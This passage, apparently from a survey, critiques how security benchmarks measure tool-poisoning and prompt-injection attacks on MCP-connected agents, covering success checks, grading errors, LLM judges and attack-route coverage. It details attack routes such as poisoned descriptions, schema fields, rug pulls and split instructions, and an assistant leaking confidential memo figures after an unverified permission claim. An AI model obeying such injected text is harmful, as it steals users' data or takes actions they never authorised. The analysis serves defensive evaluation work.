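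In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote a small set of 32 cases, all with poisoned tool descriptions. They ran each case five times on eight models, using the coding agent Cline inside isolated containers. Scripts collected file changes and server logs, and a person confirmed each successful attack. Average attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Attacks that poisoned a familiar tool succeeded more often (95.2%) than attacks that added a new one (82.8%).

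For several models, the paper reports a success rate of 99.8% on the familiar-tool cases. That figure requires at least 400 runs, but each model had only 160 in total. The success rates may well have been very high, but the procedure the paper describes cannot have produced these exact figures.

Because the tools really ran, Liu and colleagues could see what agents did after carrying out an attack. Some DeepSeek and Claude agents noticed from the result that something was wrong and tried to undo the attack, for example by restoring a deleted file. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Agents can't take back stolen data, so trying to undo the attack would not help in those cases.

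The four sets compare as follows:

| Test set | Servers | Cases | Stages covered | Execution | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox, Wang and colleagues | 45 | 1,348 in the abstract; 1,497 by adding up the patterns | Descriptions, before any call | Real tool lists; scored on the calls the model writes | Single |
| MCP Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 2,000 | Planning, calling, handling results | Live; scored mainly on the machine's final state | Multiple rounds of tool use |
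| MCP-SafetyBench, Zong and colleagues | Real servers in five domains; no total given | 245 | Descriptions and results, plus attacks through the host and the user | Live; scored on the record of the run | Up to 20 rounds of tool use |
| When the Manual Lies, Liu and colleagues | One malicious server and an unstated number of legitimate ones | 32 | Descriptions only | Live in containers; scored on files and logs | Multiple rounds of tool use |

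Other teams covered further ground. *MCPSecBench* (2025), for instance, describes 17 types of attack and tries them on products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor.

### The same model, very different scores

Several models appear in more than one set, and their attack success rates differ widely. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 61.8% of the time in MCPTox, while those using instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 2.6% of the time in MCP Security Bench. For Claude 4 Sonnet, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 66.9% of the time in MCP Security Bench and 89.7% in Liu's set. In MCP-SafetyBench, the rate for Claude 4 Sonnet ranged from 0% to 55% depending on the kind of tool poisoning.

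Differences in design explain some of the variation in results. MCPTox's poisoned tools are written to suit the server they are on, while Zhang and colleagues added the same standard message to every tool description and asked for a task unrelated to the user's request. MCPTox counts an attack as successful if the agent writes the call, but MCP Security Bench requires the file to change. Liu's tasks were easy, and agents completed more than 90% of them while under attack, so they nearly always reached the point where the attack could work. In MCP-SafetyBench, agents usually failed at the task. Nobody has run the same attacks through all four set-ups, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. A claim that a model "resists 97% of tool poisoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test set produced the number.

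All four teams report that more capable models are easier to attack, or that doing tasks well goes with being vulnerable. The usual explanation is that a model good at following instructions also follows the attacker's. This is plausible, and the reasoning results for Qwen3 support it, but the rest of the evidence is weaker than the papers suggest. In MCPTox, attack success rates did not rise steadily with model size. Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the 8b model, and the 235b model was less vulnerable than the 32b, with reasoning on or off. Attacks also succeeded about half as often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet as against GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model.

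Zong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between completing tasks under attack and resisting attacks. Performance without any attack is the better measure of ability, and its correlation with resisting attacks was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. They also found no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, though they compared different models rather than switching reasoning on and off in the same one. MCPTox's finding about reasoning therefore seems to hold for Qwen3 and perhaps for simple tasks, but it is premature to conclude that capability in general makes agents less safe.

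A fixed set of cases also lets researchers run the same attacks with and without a defence. The results were modest:

- Zhang and colleagues added a classifier that looks for risky tool calls. The average success rate fell from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%.
- Zong and colleagues put a safety warning in front of each request. The success rate went from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. It fell for seven models and rose for six.
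- Liu and colleagues put a filter based on LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, in front of two models. The rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o and rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the Gemini result that such filters can backfire. The rise is about three runs out of 160, so it shows only that the filter did not help.

### What MCPTox's authors concede

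An earlier version of the MCPTox paper listed single-turn testing as a limitation. The AAAI version omits this, but each test still ends once the researchers have recorded the model's tool calls in response to one request. This procedure cannot capture a tool description that changes after several harmless calls, as in the campaign Fogel reported. It also cannot show whether an agent that reads a private key stops there or goes on to send it to the attacker.

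MCPTox is still limited by its reliance on attack patterns that people designed. A language model filled in the details for each server, but it worked from three templates and a few examples, and nobody revised an attack after seeing it fail. Wang and colleagues say this limitation is common in prompt injection benchmarks, whose attacks tend to be generic and based on human experience. They suggest automated attacks that adapt to their target as future work, which *MCP-ITP* took up in early 2026. Until someone tests a model with such attacks, a low score on MCPTox means only that the model resisted unrevised attacks based on three known patterns.

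## When does an attack count as successful?

A test can show an attack progressing to different points. Suppose a poisoned tool description leads the investor's assistant to send a password file to an attacker's web address. A tester could record a success at any of four levels of evidence:

1. The model writes a tool call that matches the attacker's goal.
2. The framework dispatches the call, which means it passes the call to a tool to run.
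3. Network traffic reaches the attacker's address.
4. A secret that the testers planted beforehand arrives at that address.

The same runs give a lower success rate when the tester requires stronger evidence. The agent may attempt the tool call the attacker wanted, but the user may refuse it or the framework may reject it. A request that reaches the attacker may contain nothing of value.

MCPTox, from Wang and colleagues, evaluates the tool call the model writes but doesn't execute it. *MCP-ITP* reuses some of the same cases and counts an attack as successful when the model calls the attacker's target tool.

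A check on the tool calls a model writes can still be strict. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a study of injection through tool results, scores only the model's next turn. The right tool name earns 0.4 points, and the other 0.6 is split among the arguments. An attack succeeds only if it scores above 0.99, so every number has to match exactly and text has to match almost exactly.

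At least two earlier studies of MCP, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues, judged attacks by their actual effects. Shaikh and Montaruli cite both, but wrongly state that all earlier work on MCP measured whether the model produced a matching call and never whether the call did harm.

The result of a check for side effects can depend on when it is run. In Liu's procedure, a person runs the checking script after the agent has responded. If the agent has already deleted and restored a file, a check of the final state could miss the attack. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they scored the runs in which agents undid an attack.

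The four levels describe theft, and attacks with other goals need other evidence, such as the broker's record of an order. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) uses separate checks for the two kinds of harm. One check is whether protected content reached a destination the attacker controls, and the other is whether the agent took a high-impact action, such as a payment, with a target or value the attacker chose. Both checks use the log of protocol messages and the state of the test environment. They disregard the agent's own account because agents can leave out or misdescribe the tools they used. The log must also connect the attacker's text to the harm. Over 2,579 runs with four models, 31.9% of all attacks and 22.6% of the tool poisoning attacks succeeded.

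### One set of runs, three success rates

Shaikh and Montaruli collected several levels of evidence from the same runs, so their data show how much the choice of level matters. They planted a file containing a unique marker in the agent's workspace and set up a monitored web server to act as the attacker's. They then applied two automatic checks to each run.

An attack counts as successful if either of two checks finds evidence of it. The first check collects tool calls from the transcript and from the malicious MCP server's own log, then searches their arguments for the monitored server's address or the marker. It also counts any call that reads the planted file. The malicious server's log is necessary because several frameworks disguise tool names in the transcript, which would hide some calls. The second check searches the monitored server's log for requests that arrived during the run.

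The checks found 2,113 successes in 9,215 valid runs:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Success rate if this is the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dispatched call only | 1,371 | 64.9% | 22.9% |
| A request at the monitored server, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 8.1% |
| The secret at the monitored server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The last column is cumulative. For example, 487 + 255 = 742 runs produced traffic, and 742 / 9,215 is 8.1%.

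The 2.8% figure is not a corrected success rate, because the test's design made network traffic impossible in nearly all of the 1,371 runs with only a dispatched call. In 290 of these runs, the agent read the planted file, which involves no network. In another 1,067, the agent put the monitored server's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built to record the call and return a dummy reply. In the other 14, the agent called tools that the scenario prohibited.

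In a real attack, those 1,067 calls could be as harmful as the ones that produced traffic, because the attacker runs the malicious server and receives anything the agent puts in the arguments. Shaikh and Montaruli do not report how many of these calls contained the secret. Only about a third of the 742 runs with traffic delivered the secret, so the 22.9% is not a theft rate either. The actual theft rate presumably lies between the two figures.

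The researchers say both checks confirmed all 742 runs with traffic, but 13 of those runs had only the server log as evidence, so both checks confirmed 729. They also read 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed verdict, and found that their judgements agreed with the automatic ones, though they give no rate of agreement. A separate search of the failed runs found no case where the marker had gone to another address.

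### Matching the tool or matching the arguments

A check on tool calls can be badly wrong if it compares only the tools' names, because an order for the right shares and an order for the wrong shares use the same tool. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found this error in a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which the paper does not name, and measured its size. In 258 recorded attack runs, counting any use of the attacker's target tool gave a success rate of 21.7%, while also checking the arguments gave 1.2%. The difference came from 53 runs in which the agent had used the tool as the user's task required.

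Shaw placed the attacks in emails, files and databases, not tool descriptions, so these percentages do not apply to tool poisoning. The error could be larger for tool poisoning because in parameter tampering, the user's request and the attack always use the same tool. A check on tool names would therefore count every completed request as a successful attack.

MCPTox counts a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack, although an attacker who receives data through that tool would have little reason to do so. This choice can also make a large difference to the measured success rate. When *MCP-ITP* re-ran MCPTox's implicit function hijacking cases on Qwen3-235b without reasoning, the attack succeeded by MCPTox's definition in 8.0% of runs, but the model called the poisoned tool in another 43.6%. Counting both as successes would give a rate of 51.6%.

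### When the label decides the result

Ahmed and Abbas found a less obvious error in their own experiments. They gave four small open-weight models a set of mock tools, including one that read internal notes and one that wrote to an outbox. The tool metadata was clean in some runs and poisoned in others. Some user requests legitimately required more than one tool.

The grading program received a flag indicating whether the metadata was poisoned. If the flag was on and the agent had used at least two tools, the program could record a successful attack without checking whether the user had asked for both. An agent that did exactly what the user wanted therefore passed when the metadata was clean but counted as compromised when it was poisoned. Because clean runs could never be graded "attack success", the poisoned metadata was bound to look effective.

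Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple test for this fault. Let *B* be the record of what the agent did, and let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be two labels for the experimental condition. A grading rule *f* should satisfy

*f*(*B*, *T*₀) = *f*(*B*, *T*₁)

Changing the label must not change the grade if the behaviour stays the same. The old program failed this test. Turning off the flag removed the "attack success" grade from 31 of the 180 distinct requests in the experiments.

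They then wrote a new grading program that never received the label. Of 70 requests that the old program had graded as successful or attempted attacks, 58 were authorised completions of the user's task. There were three verified thefts, in which the agent read a protected note and sent it to an unauthorised destination. Matching hashes showed that the text it sent was the text it had read. In a fourth case, the agent sent a weather report to a recipient the user had not named.

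All three thefts happened with poisoned metadata, but this is weak evidence that the poisoning caused them. The relevant comparison has 168 requests, 112 of them poisoned. If the three thefts had fallen among the requests at random, the chance of all three landing on poisoned ones would be

(112 × 111 × 110) / (168 × 167 × 166) ≈ 29%

The old program had passed its software tests, partly because one of them contained the same mistaken assumption. A rule that passes the relabelling test can still be disputed. Two reviewers who could not see the labels examined 96 requests and agreed on all of them, but they disagreed with the new program on four. One of the four was the weather report, which the reviewers considered a successful attack and the program labelled only an attempt.

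Shaikh and Montaruli's search for the monitored server's address is much less exposed to this problem, since an agent is very unlikely to come up with that address in a clean run. The 290 file reads are less certain because the researchers did not run the same tasks without poisoning, and some agents might have opened the planted file anyway.

### Checking a red-teaming service against the application

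Developers can now use automated services that attack an agent and grade the results. A service may find nothing because the agent resisted or because the attacks were poor, and a success it reports may be a grading error.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks these services against what happened in the application. It uses 46 attack scenarios in ten independently developed applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant and a trading agent. Each scenario specifies the starting state, a security policy, the violation the attacker should cause, and the limits on the attacker's access. Each also has its own success check, which inspects the application's records and ignores the service's verdict. In one online shop scenario, the check looks for real customer data in outgoing emails. It compares the records with their starting state so that older data does not count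 as an effect of the attack.

Zhou and colleagues connected four services to the scenarios but have reported only two test episodes, both with one of those services, Promptfoo. In one, Promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent to make it post a secret key. The agent never posted the key, and the check recorded a failure. The agent's first reply contained the beginning of a hash of the key, but the check searched only for the key itself. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether a partial disclosure like this should count.

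In the other episode, a requester asked an office assistant for figures from a confidential memo that a second agent held. The assistant refused at first, but by the fifth message it had accepted the requester's unverified claim to have permission, obtained the figures from the second agent and posted them in a group chat. The check found all three protected values there. A test that ended at the first refusal would have recorded the attack as a failure.

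Two episodes are too few to establish a success rate. The paper also doesn't report Promptfoo's own verdict on either episode, so it provides no evidence of how often such a service grades itself wrongly. The attacks arrive through messages and outside content, not tool metadata, but the method should carry over because a check on the broker's order records would work wherever the attacker had placed the text.

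### Language models as judges

When no single record shows whether an attack succeeded, testers often have a language model read the transcript and decide. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-use agents, compared such a judge with people who could not see its verdicts. The judge and the people agreed on 96 of 100 runs. In the other four, the judge reported a successful attack and the people did not.

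Errors in that direction matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a judge recognises every real success but also flags 5% of failed attacks by mistake. If the true success rate is *p*, the reported rate is

*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

If a judge catches every successful attack but also counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, it will report a true success rate of 60% as 62%, which is a small error. But a true rate of 1% will be reported as about 6%, and most of those reported successes will be the judge's mistakes. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks on some recent models succeed only 1% or 2% of the time, and a judge with this error rate could not measure rates that low.

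*AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents connected to business software, used Claude Haiku as both attacker and judge. To check for bias, its researchers had GPT-5.4 regrade 178 of the attempts. In 92.1% of cases, the two models agreed on whether there was any harm. GPT-5.4 found harm in 11 attempts that Haiku had called failures, and only Haiku found harm in three others.

The judges could also call an attack a partial success, and counting these as successes changed the success rate more than switching judges did. The rate including partial successes was 51.7% according to Haiku and 56.2% according to GPT-5.4. The rate for full successes alone was 36.5% and 34.8%, respectively. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may make the same mistakes.

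Clear instructions to the judge may help. *MetaPI* (2026), another prompt injection benchmark, tells its judge to report a success only if the record clearly shows that the agent departed from the user's task in the way the attacker intended. Actions that match the legitimate task do not count, which should prevent the error Shaw found.

### Which runs belong in the denominator

Some runs end without a usable result. If there are *s* successes, *f* failures and *e* unusable runs, most of these studies report *s*/(*s* + *f*). The rate over all the runs could lie anywhere from

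*s*/(*s* + *f* + *e*) to (*s* + *e*)/(*s* + *f* + *e*)

depending on how the unusable runs would have turned out. MCPTox and *MCP-ITP* both leave out invalid model outputs, and neither paper gives the number for each model. This could matter a great deal for a weak model. With 60 successes, 40 failures and 50 invalid outputs, a tester would report 60%, but the range would be 40% to 73%.

Shaikh and Montaruli publish their errors, which are concentrated in a few combinations of model and framework. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded in two of 465 valid runs (0.4%). In about 70 more runs, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. Counting all of those as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%.

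That figure is an upper limit, not a likely value, because the agent did nothing in those runs. A company deploying the agent benefits from the filter and could reasonably count the blocked runs as resistance, but a researcher can't tell from them whether the model itself would obey a poisoned description.

The opposite problem arose with the framework Pydantic AI, which rejects duplicate tool names. In 250 runs the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name, so the set-up failed and the model never received a request. Shaikh and Montaruli counted these runs as resistance. Leaving them out would raise the framework's attack success rate from 16.6% to 25.0%.

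Shaw found a more serious case in the audited benchmark. The benchmark's software inserted the attack text only when a field in the test case matched one of four fixed phrases, so 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached the agent. Every test case still counted as an attack. The benchmark had reported a success rate of 62.8% against Llama 3.1 8B. In Shaw's corrected version, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the model read the attack text in 41 of them. The two rates come from largely different attacks, so the drop does not show that the model is safe.

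Another model in Shaw's study could not produce valid tool calls and failed all ten trivial tasks, so Shaw describes its security as unmeasurable. Ahmed and Abbas could not interpret 84 of their 180 requests, including all 45 for one model, and reported these separately instead of counting them as resistance. Zhou and colleagues likewise do not treat failed deliveries and timeouts as signs that an agent is secure.

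### From 1.2% to 48.2%

Two papers can get very different results from the same test cases. *MCP-ITP*, which shares two authors with MCPTox, re-ran MCPTox's 548 implicit function hijacking cases as a baseline for its own attacks. Twelve model settings appear in both papers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate was 1.2% in the original and 48.2% in the re-run. The other eleven settings differed by at most 10.6 percentage points, and half of them by 2.7 points or less.

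Chance cannot account for the gap, because random variation over several hundred cases would move a rate near 48% by only about four points either way. The wording of the attacks doesn't explain it either. *MCP-ITP* does not specify whether it used MCPTox's plain descriptions or one of the two versions with emphatic phrases. But averaged over all three versions, GPT-3.5-turbo's original rate was only 3.1%, while the original rates in the other eleven settings were within 6.4 points of the re-run.

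Neither paper explains the difference, and *MCP-ITP* does not mention it. There are several possible causes:

- The provider may have changed the model behind the name "GPT-3.5-turbo".
- The model may have produced many more invalid outputs in one experiment than in the other, and both papers exclude these.
- The two teams may have applied different success checks. MCPTox requires a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's action, while *MCP-ITP* describes success as calling the target tool. A looser check should have raised the other models' rates too, unless GPT-3.5-turbo was unusually prone to calling the right tool with the wrong arguments.
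- One of the figures may simply be a mistake.

The discrepancy affects one of *MCP-ITP*'s main results. The paper presents its highest success rate, 84.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo, as an increase from 48.2%, but the original figure is 1.2%. The team also ran each setting only once.

Ahmed and Abbas's faulty grades were perfectly repeatable, so repeating an experiment with the same software would not necessarily reveal the cause. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their full set of tests twice. The overall success rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points, and individual verdicts matched in 93.5% of cases. Chance therefore had little effect on the total, but both runs used the same code and model versions, so a mistake in the code would have appeared in both.

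Better records would make such discrepancies easier to trace. *MetaPI* stores each result under a key computed from the attack, the defence, the system prompt, the step limit and a fingerprint of every model that could affect the outcome. If both teams had kept records like these, a reader could check whether they had tested the same version of GPT-3.5-turbo with the same prompt.

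## Which attack routes must a test cover?

Even if the success check is faultless, an attack success rate describes only the attacks the testers tried. Testers therefore need a list of the routes an attack can take and a way to tell how many of them their tests cover.

### Six choices for one tool

Take the currency converter from the investor's assistant. Someone who wants to poison it has at least six choices to make:

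- **Entry point.** The text can go in the tool's name, description, input schema, labels (such as "read-only") or results.
- **Step affected.** It can change which tool the agent selects, how it fills in a call, or how it interprets a result.
- **Trigger.** The attack can start when the user asks for a conversion, when the user asks for something that doesn't involve the converter, or only under a further condition, such as a certain word in the conversation.
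- **Goal.** The attacker may want to steal data, cause an action the user never intended, or leave something behind for later.
- **Number of servers.** The attack can stay within the converter's own server or make use of another server's tools, such as the broker's.
- **Time.** The text can be present when the user approves the server, appear after approval, or take effect in a later session.

These choices give 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 810 combinations. A poisoned result cannot work if the agent never calls the converter, which rules out 54 and leaves 756. This count assumes one tool, with one attack wording and one user request per combination. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 12 frameworks with 18 models, or 216 pairings. Running 756 attacks on each pairing would take 163,296 runs, while their whole study covered 9,720 combinations.

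Software testers often handle this kind of growth by covering pairs, choosing cases so that each value of one dimension appears at least once with each value of every other. For the converter this takes at least 15 cases, because each of the five entry points must be paired with each of the three steps, and a well-chosen set need not be much larger. But a set that covers every pair can still miss attacks that depend on three or more choices at once. For example, it could leave out the combination in the campaign that Fogel reported, where the server changed its metadata after approval, waited for three tool calls before doing so, and targeted login keys.

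### Twenty-five classes

Most researchers have described the attack space as a list of types instead of a grid. Shaikh and Montaruli merged eight earlier classifications into one list of 25 classes, seven of which they consider entirely new. They keep two classes separate if either the root cause or the entry point differs. For example, encoded text and invisible characters can both enter through a tool description, but they are separate classes because their root causes differ. The model has to decode encoded text, whereas it reads invisible characters directly and a person can't see them on screen.

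Several classes of attack use text that the agent reads before it starts the user's task, including tool descriptions, schema fields, labels and newly registered tools. Others use text that arrives during the task, such as tool results, server notifications and stored memory. A third group disguises an instruction or splits it up. In the remaining classes, one tool's description refers to another tool, one agent passes an instruction to the next, or a description changes after approval.

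The classes therefore mix several of the six dimensions. A rug pull that puts encoded text in a schema field would fit three classes, at least by name. A taxonomy that Meta researchers built for X-AgentRed, a red-teaming system, avoids this by keeping separate lists of ten harmful outcomes and twelve contributing factors and giving each scenario one label from each list.

Class counts also depend on how researchers define each class, so testing "90% of classes" means something different under each scheme. *MCP-38* (2026) lists 38 threat patterns, but it isn't necessarily more thorough than a list of 25, because it treats invisible characters, signals that a tool is preferred and instructions about parameters as examples of a single pattern, tool description poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli put invisible characters and parameter attacks in classes of their own. *MCPXKIT* (2025) separates attacks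 on a single tool from attacks involving several, and counts adding to, deleting and modifying files as three attacks.

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote 45 scenarios for 23 of their 25 classes. They did not test prompt templates, because the frameworks offered no way to attack through them. Version downgrades also went untested, because the candidate scenario worked by claiming false authority and they moved it to that class. They aimed 26 of the 45 scenarios at tool descriptions, partly because earlier studies had concentrated there and partly because no other route was open in all the frameworks. This emphasis suits a comparison of frameworks, but it leaves most other routes with a single scenario.

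Four classes are included but not actually tested: streamed responses, server notifications, tools registered during a session, and semantic shadowing, in which one tool interferes with the meaning of another. In each case, the tool description refers to a transport mechanism that the test never uses, so the scenario measures whether a model believes a claim about how a message arrived. Excluding these four leaves 19 classes.

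The list of possible routes also changes with the protocol. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests on 22–24 July 2026, just before the protocol's largest revision since its launch came out on 28 July. Kale (2026) writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to developers and the machines that run their software. The same release introduced server-supplied user interfaces, which may become another entry point and are not listed by name in any of the 25 classes.

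### What the average depends on

Success rates varied widely between classes. The table gives seven of the 14 rows that Shaikh and Montaruli report. Any dispatched call to the attacker's target counts as a success. The scenario counts follow from the numbers of runs, since each scenario could run on at most 216 pairings of framework and model.

| Class | Scenarios | Valid runs | Attack success rate |
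|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding (controlling the values in a call) | 1 | 208 | 51.9% |
| Tool poisoning through descriptions | 26 | 5,359 | 27.2% |
| Confused deputy (misusing a trusted tool's permissions) | 3 | 627 | 25.7% |
| False labels | 1 | 206 | 24.3% |
| Memory poisoning | 5 | 1,025 | 11.5% |
| Dynamic registration | 1 | 209 | 3.8% |
| Invisible characters | 1 | 209 | 0.0% |

The overall rate of 22.9% pools all the runs, so each class counts in proportion to its size. If class *c* has *n_c* valid runs out of a total of *N*, and a success rate of *r_c*, the pooled rate is

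Σ (*n_c* / *N*) *r_c*

Descriptions supply 58% of the runs, so they carry 58% of the weight in the pooled average. Weighting all 14 reported classes equally would give an average of 17.8%, and pooling only the runs outside the description row would give 16.9%. The three averages differ only because the mix of attacks changes, since the agents' behavior is the same in each calculation.

The attack success rate a deployed agent would face depends on which routes attackers use, so none of these rates measures it. If half the attackers used parameter binding and half used descriptions, the rate would be about 40%. An attacker who knew the results would pick the most successful route, so a defender might reasonably give more weight to the highest rate than to any average.

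The highest rate, 51.9%, is also among the least certain because it comes from a single parameter binding scenario, repeated across frameworks and models. Ten of the 14 rows likewise rest on one scenario each, including the row for invisible characters, where the rate is zero. That scenario failed in all 209 attempts, so it probably works less than 2% of the time on the systems tested, but a different use of invisible characters could succeed more often.

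Fourteen rows are also too few to show separate results for 23 attack classes. Rug pulls and schema-field attacks have no rate of their own, and the large description row combines several classes. One of those classes succeeded 66.0% of the time, above the 51.9% that the paper presents as the highest rate for any class. It is also unclear why Shaikh and Montaruli report 120 runs for attacks passed between agents, since they say they tested these in only one framework, AG2, which would give 18 runs with 18 models.

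The missing schema row matters because the researchers conclude that models may not treat text found only in schema fields as instructions. The most successful attack in Zhang and colleagues' MCP Security Bench added a parameter to the schema, which suggests otherwise. The attack's request was nearly harmless, so both findings could be right, but a tester has no good reason to leave out the schema.

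### Measuring how much a test has covered

A tester can count the tools that an agent used during a test. If *U_i* is the set of tools used in run *i* and *T* is the set of all available tools, coverage after *k* runs is

|*U*₁ ∪ … ∪ *U_k*| / |*T*|

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in October in a simulated set of 30 online services with 914 tools. The system first has a language model describe what each tool does, what it needs to run, and what harm it could cause. It then links two tools wherever the first can supply something the second needs. For example, a tool that creates a document can supply one for another tool to share. Starting from a tool that could cause a chosen harm, the system follows these links backwards at random to build a path, then writes an ordinary user request that might lead an agent along it. If the agent does harm, the system tries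 other tools in the same path. If the agent gets stuck, the system works out what was missing and rebuilds the earlier steps.

With 250 scenarios for each of four models, X-AgentRed used 41.5% of the tools on average. STAC and TRACE, two earlier methods that rely more on a language model to propose combinations, used 13.9% and 23.7%. X-AgentRed produced confirmed harm in 19.2% of scenarios, compared with 10.5% for STAC and 2.7% for TRACE.

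The comparison is not entirely fair because the researchers did not give the three methods equal budgets. X-AgentRed's runs averaged 23.2 tool calls, against 7.8 for STAC and 3.3 for TRACE, and an agent that makes more calls will usually use more tools. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. The measure counts a tool after a single harmless call, so a counted tool may not have been tested thoroughly.

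Combinations of tools are much harder to cover than individual tools. They matter for attacks in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. X-AgentRed's map contains 29,367 links between tools, while 250 runs averaging 23.2 calls contain about 5,550 consecutive pairs of calls. Even if every pair were different and matched a link, the runs would cover only 19% of the links.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) describes another approach, which is to look for what an existing test set has missed. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that a user might plausibly trigger, then identifies whether each could go wrong when the agent looks something up, when it acts, or when it should check the outcome. The model then turns these into concrete test cases, varying the user's job and how much discretion the user gives the agent.

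The researchers then turn the existing benchmark into a set of rules. For each of its cases, a model writes a rule that would have prevented the failure, and the researchers reduce these to a short list. They add the rules to the agent's instructions one by one and rerun the new cases. A case that is still unsafe under every rule counts as uncovered:

uncovered rate = cases still unsafe under all the rules / all new cases

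A new case counts as different only if the benchmark's own lessons don't prevent it. This avoids having to judge whether two cases look alike.

Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, Chen and colleagues report that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour was not covered. The uncovered rate averages 31% for the three older models in their main experiment. For GPT-5, which they tested in five environments, it was between 6.6% and 13.4%. A benchmark's completeness doesn't depend on which model is tested, so the uncovered rate must partly reflect how well the agent follows and generalises the rules. Comparing two benchmarks by this rate makes sense only with the same agent.

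Chen and colleagues also plot the uncovered rate as they add cases, and treat its rise and eventual levelling off as a coverage curve. A rate is a poor measure of coverage because, if the cases came in random order, the expected share that stayed unsafe would be the same after ten cases as after a hundred. A rising curve therefore suggests that the later cases were harder. It would be better to plot the number of distinct failures, which never falls and levels off when the generator starts repeating itself.

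The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next successful attack will use a mechanism not yet seen. If testers sort *n* successful attacks by mechanism and *n*₁ mechanisms occurred exactly once, that chance is about *n*₁/*n*. With 200 successes and 30 mechanisms seen once, it would be 15%. The estimate applies only to further attacks from the same source, so it could be close to zero for a generator that never writes schema attacks, even though that whole route is untested.

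Neither study is specific to tool poisoning. Chen and colleagues assume no attacker, and the harm in their cases comes from ambiguous requests or careless agents. Jung and colleagues include prompt injection and compromised suppliers among their contributing factors but do not aim to cover poisoned metadata. Both methods could be adapted to test for tool poisoning. For example, a tester could derive defensive rules from MCPTox's cases, give them to an agent, and count how many newly written poisoned tools still succeed against it.

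### Routes that a single request misses

Shaikh and Montaruli gave the agent one user request per run, as did several of the earlier test sets, but some attacks need more than one.

A rug pull needs at least two versions of a description. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that the protocol has no way to pin a description to a version. In all 12 frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined, the agent requests the tool list at most once per session, so a description that changes mid-session would not reach the model until the next session. None of the frameworks compares the new text with the old.

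A proper test would approve a harmless tool description, replace it with a poisoned one in a second session, and separately record whether the software noticed the change, whether it asked the user for approval again, and whether the agent obeyed the poisoned description. If the software always asks again, the test also has to include the user's decision.

How often attackers have an opportunity for a rug pull depends on how people install tools. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarises a white paper by Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents. MCP servers set to use the latest version fetch new packages every time an agent loads them. Agent skills, files of written instructions that an agent loads into its context, usually change only when someone updates them by hand, so Noma considers them more resistant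 to this attack.

Greater resistance does not rule out a successful attack. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Zenity Labs, which investigated the campaign, found 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills. The download count does not show how many people were harmed, but the attackers did change a product after people had come to trust it.

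Other attacks use several tools at once. *ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) splits an instruction among several tool descriptions. It reports an average success rate above 90% in four scenarios on two MCP clients, with a lower risk of detection than when the whole instruction is in one description. A test case with one poisoned tool and one request cannot represent such an attack. The tester has to test sets of tools, and the number of sets grows quickly. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

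A test for effects that last from one session to the next needs a gap between cause and harm. For example, the converter might leave a false note in the assistant's memory on Monday, and the investor might remove the converter before ordering shares on Thursday. Shaikh and Montaruli report success rates of 11.5% for memory poisoning and 18.2% for what they call cross-phase persistence. Because each run had only one user request, these figures are weak evidence of whether the effect would last until Thursday. Testing this would require a second request in a new session, ideally with the malicious server disconnected.

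Web pages are another attack route because WebMCP, a new protocol, lets a website offer tools directly to an agent working in the user's browser. These tools can change while the page is open, and any script on the page may be able to change them. Many sites load scripts from advertisers and other outside companies, so an attacker who compromises one of those scripts could poison a legitimate site's tools. The user would not have installed a malicious server, and there would be no approval step at which to inspect one.

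In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested tool poisoning on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had four tasks, ranging from searching for an article to updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker. Two attacks that replaced a legitimate tool succeeded 94% and 100% of the time, but the agents then completed fewer than 20% of their tasks, so a user would probably notice a problem. Three attacks that relied on misleading metadata succeeded 36% to 61% of the time, but the agents still completed more than 80% of their tasks, which makes these attacks harder to spot.

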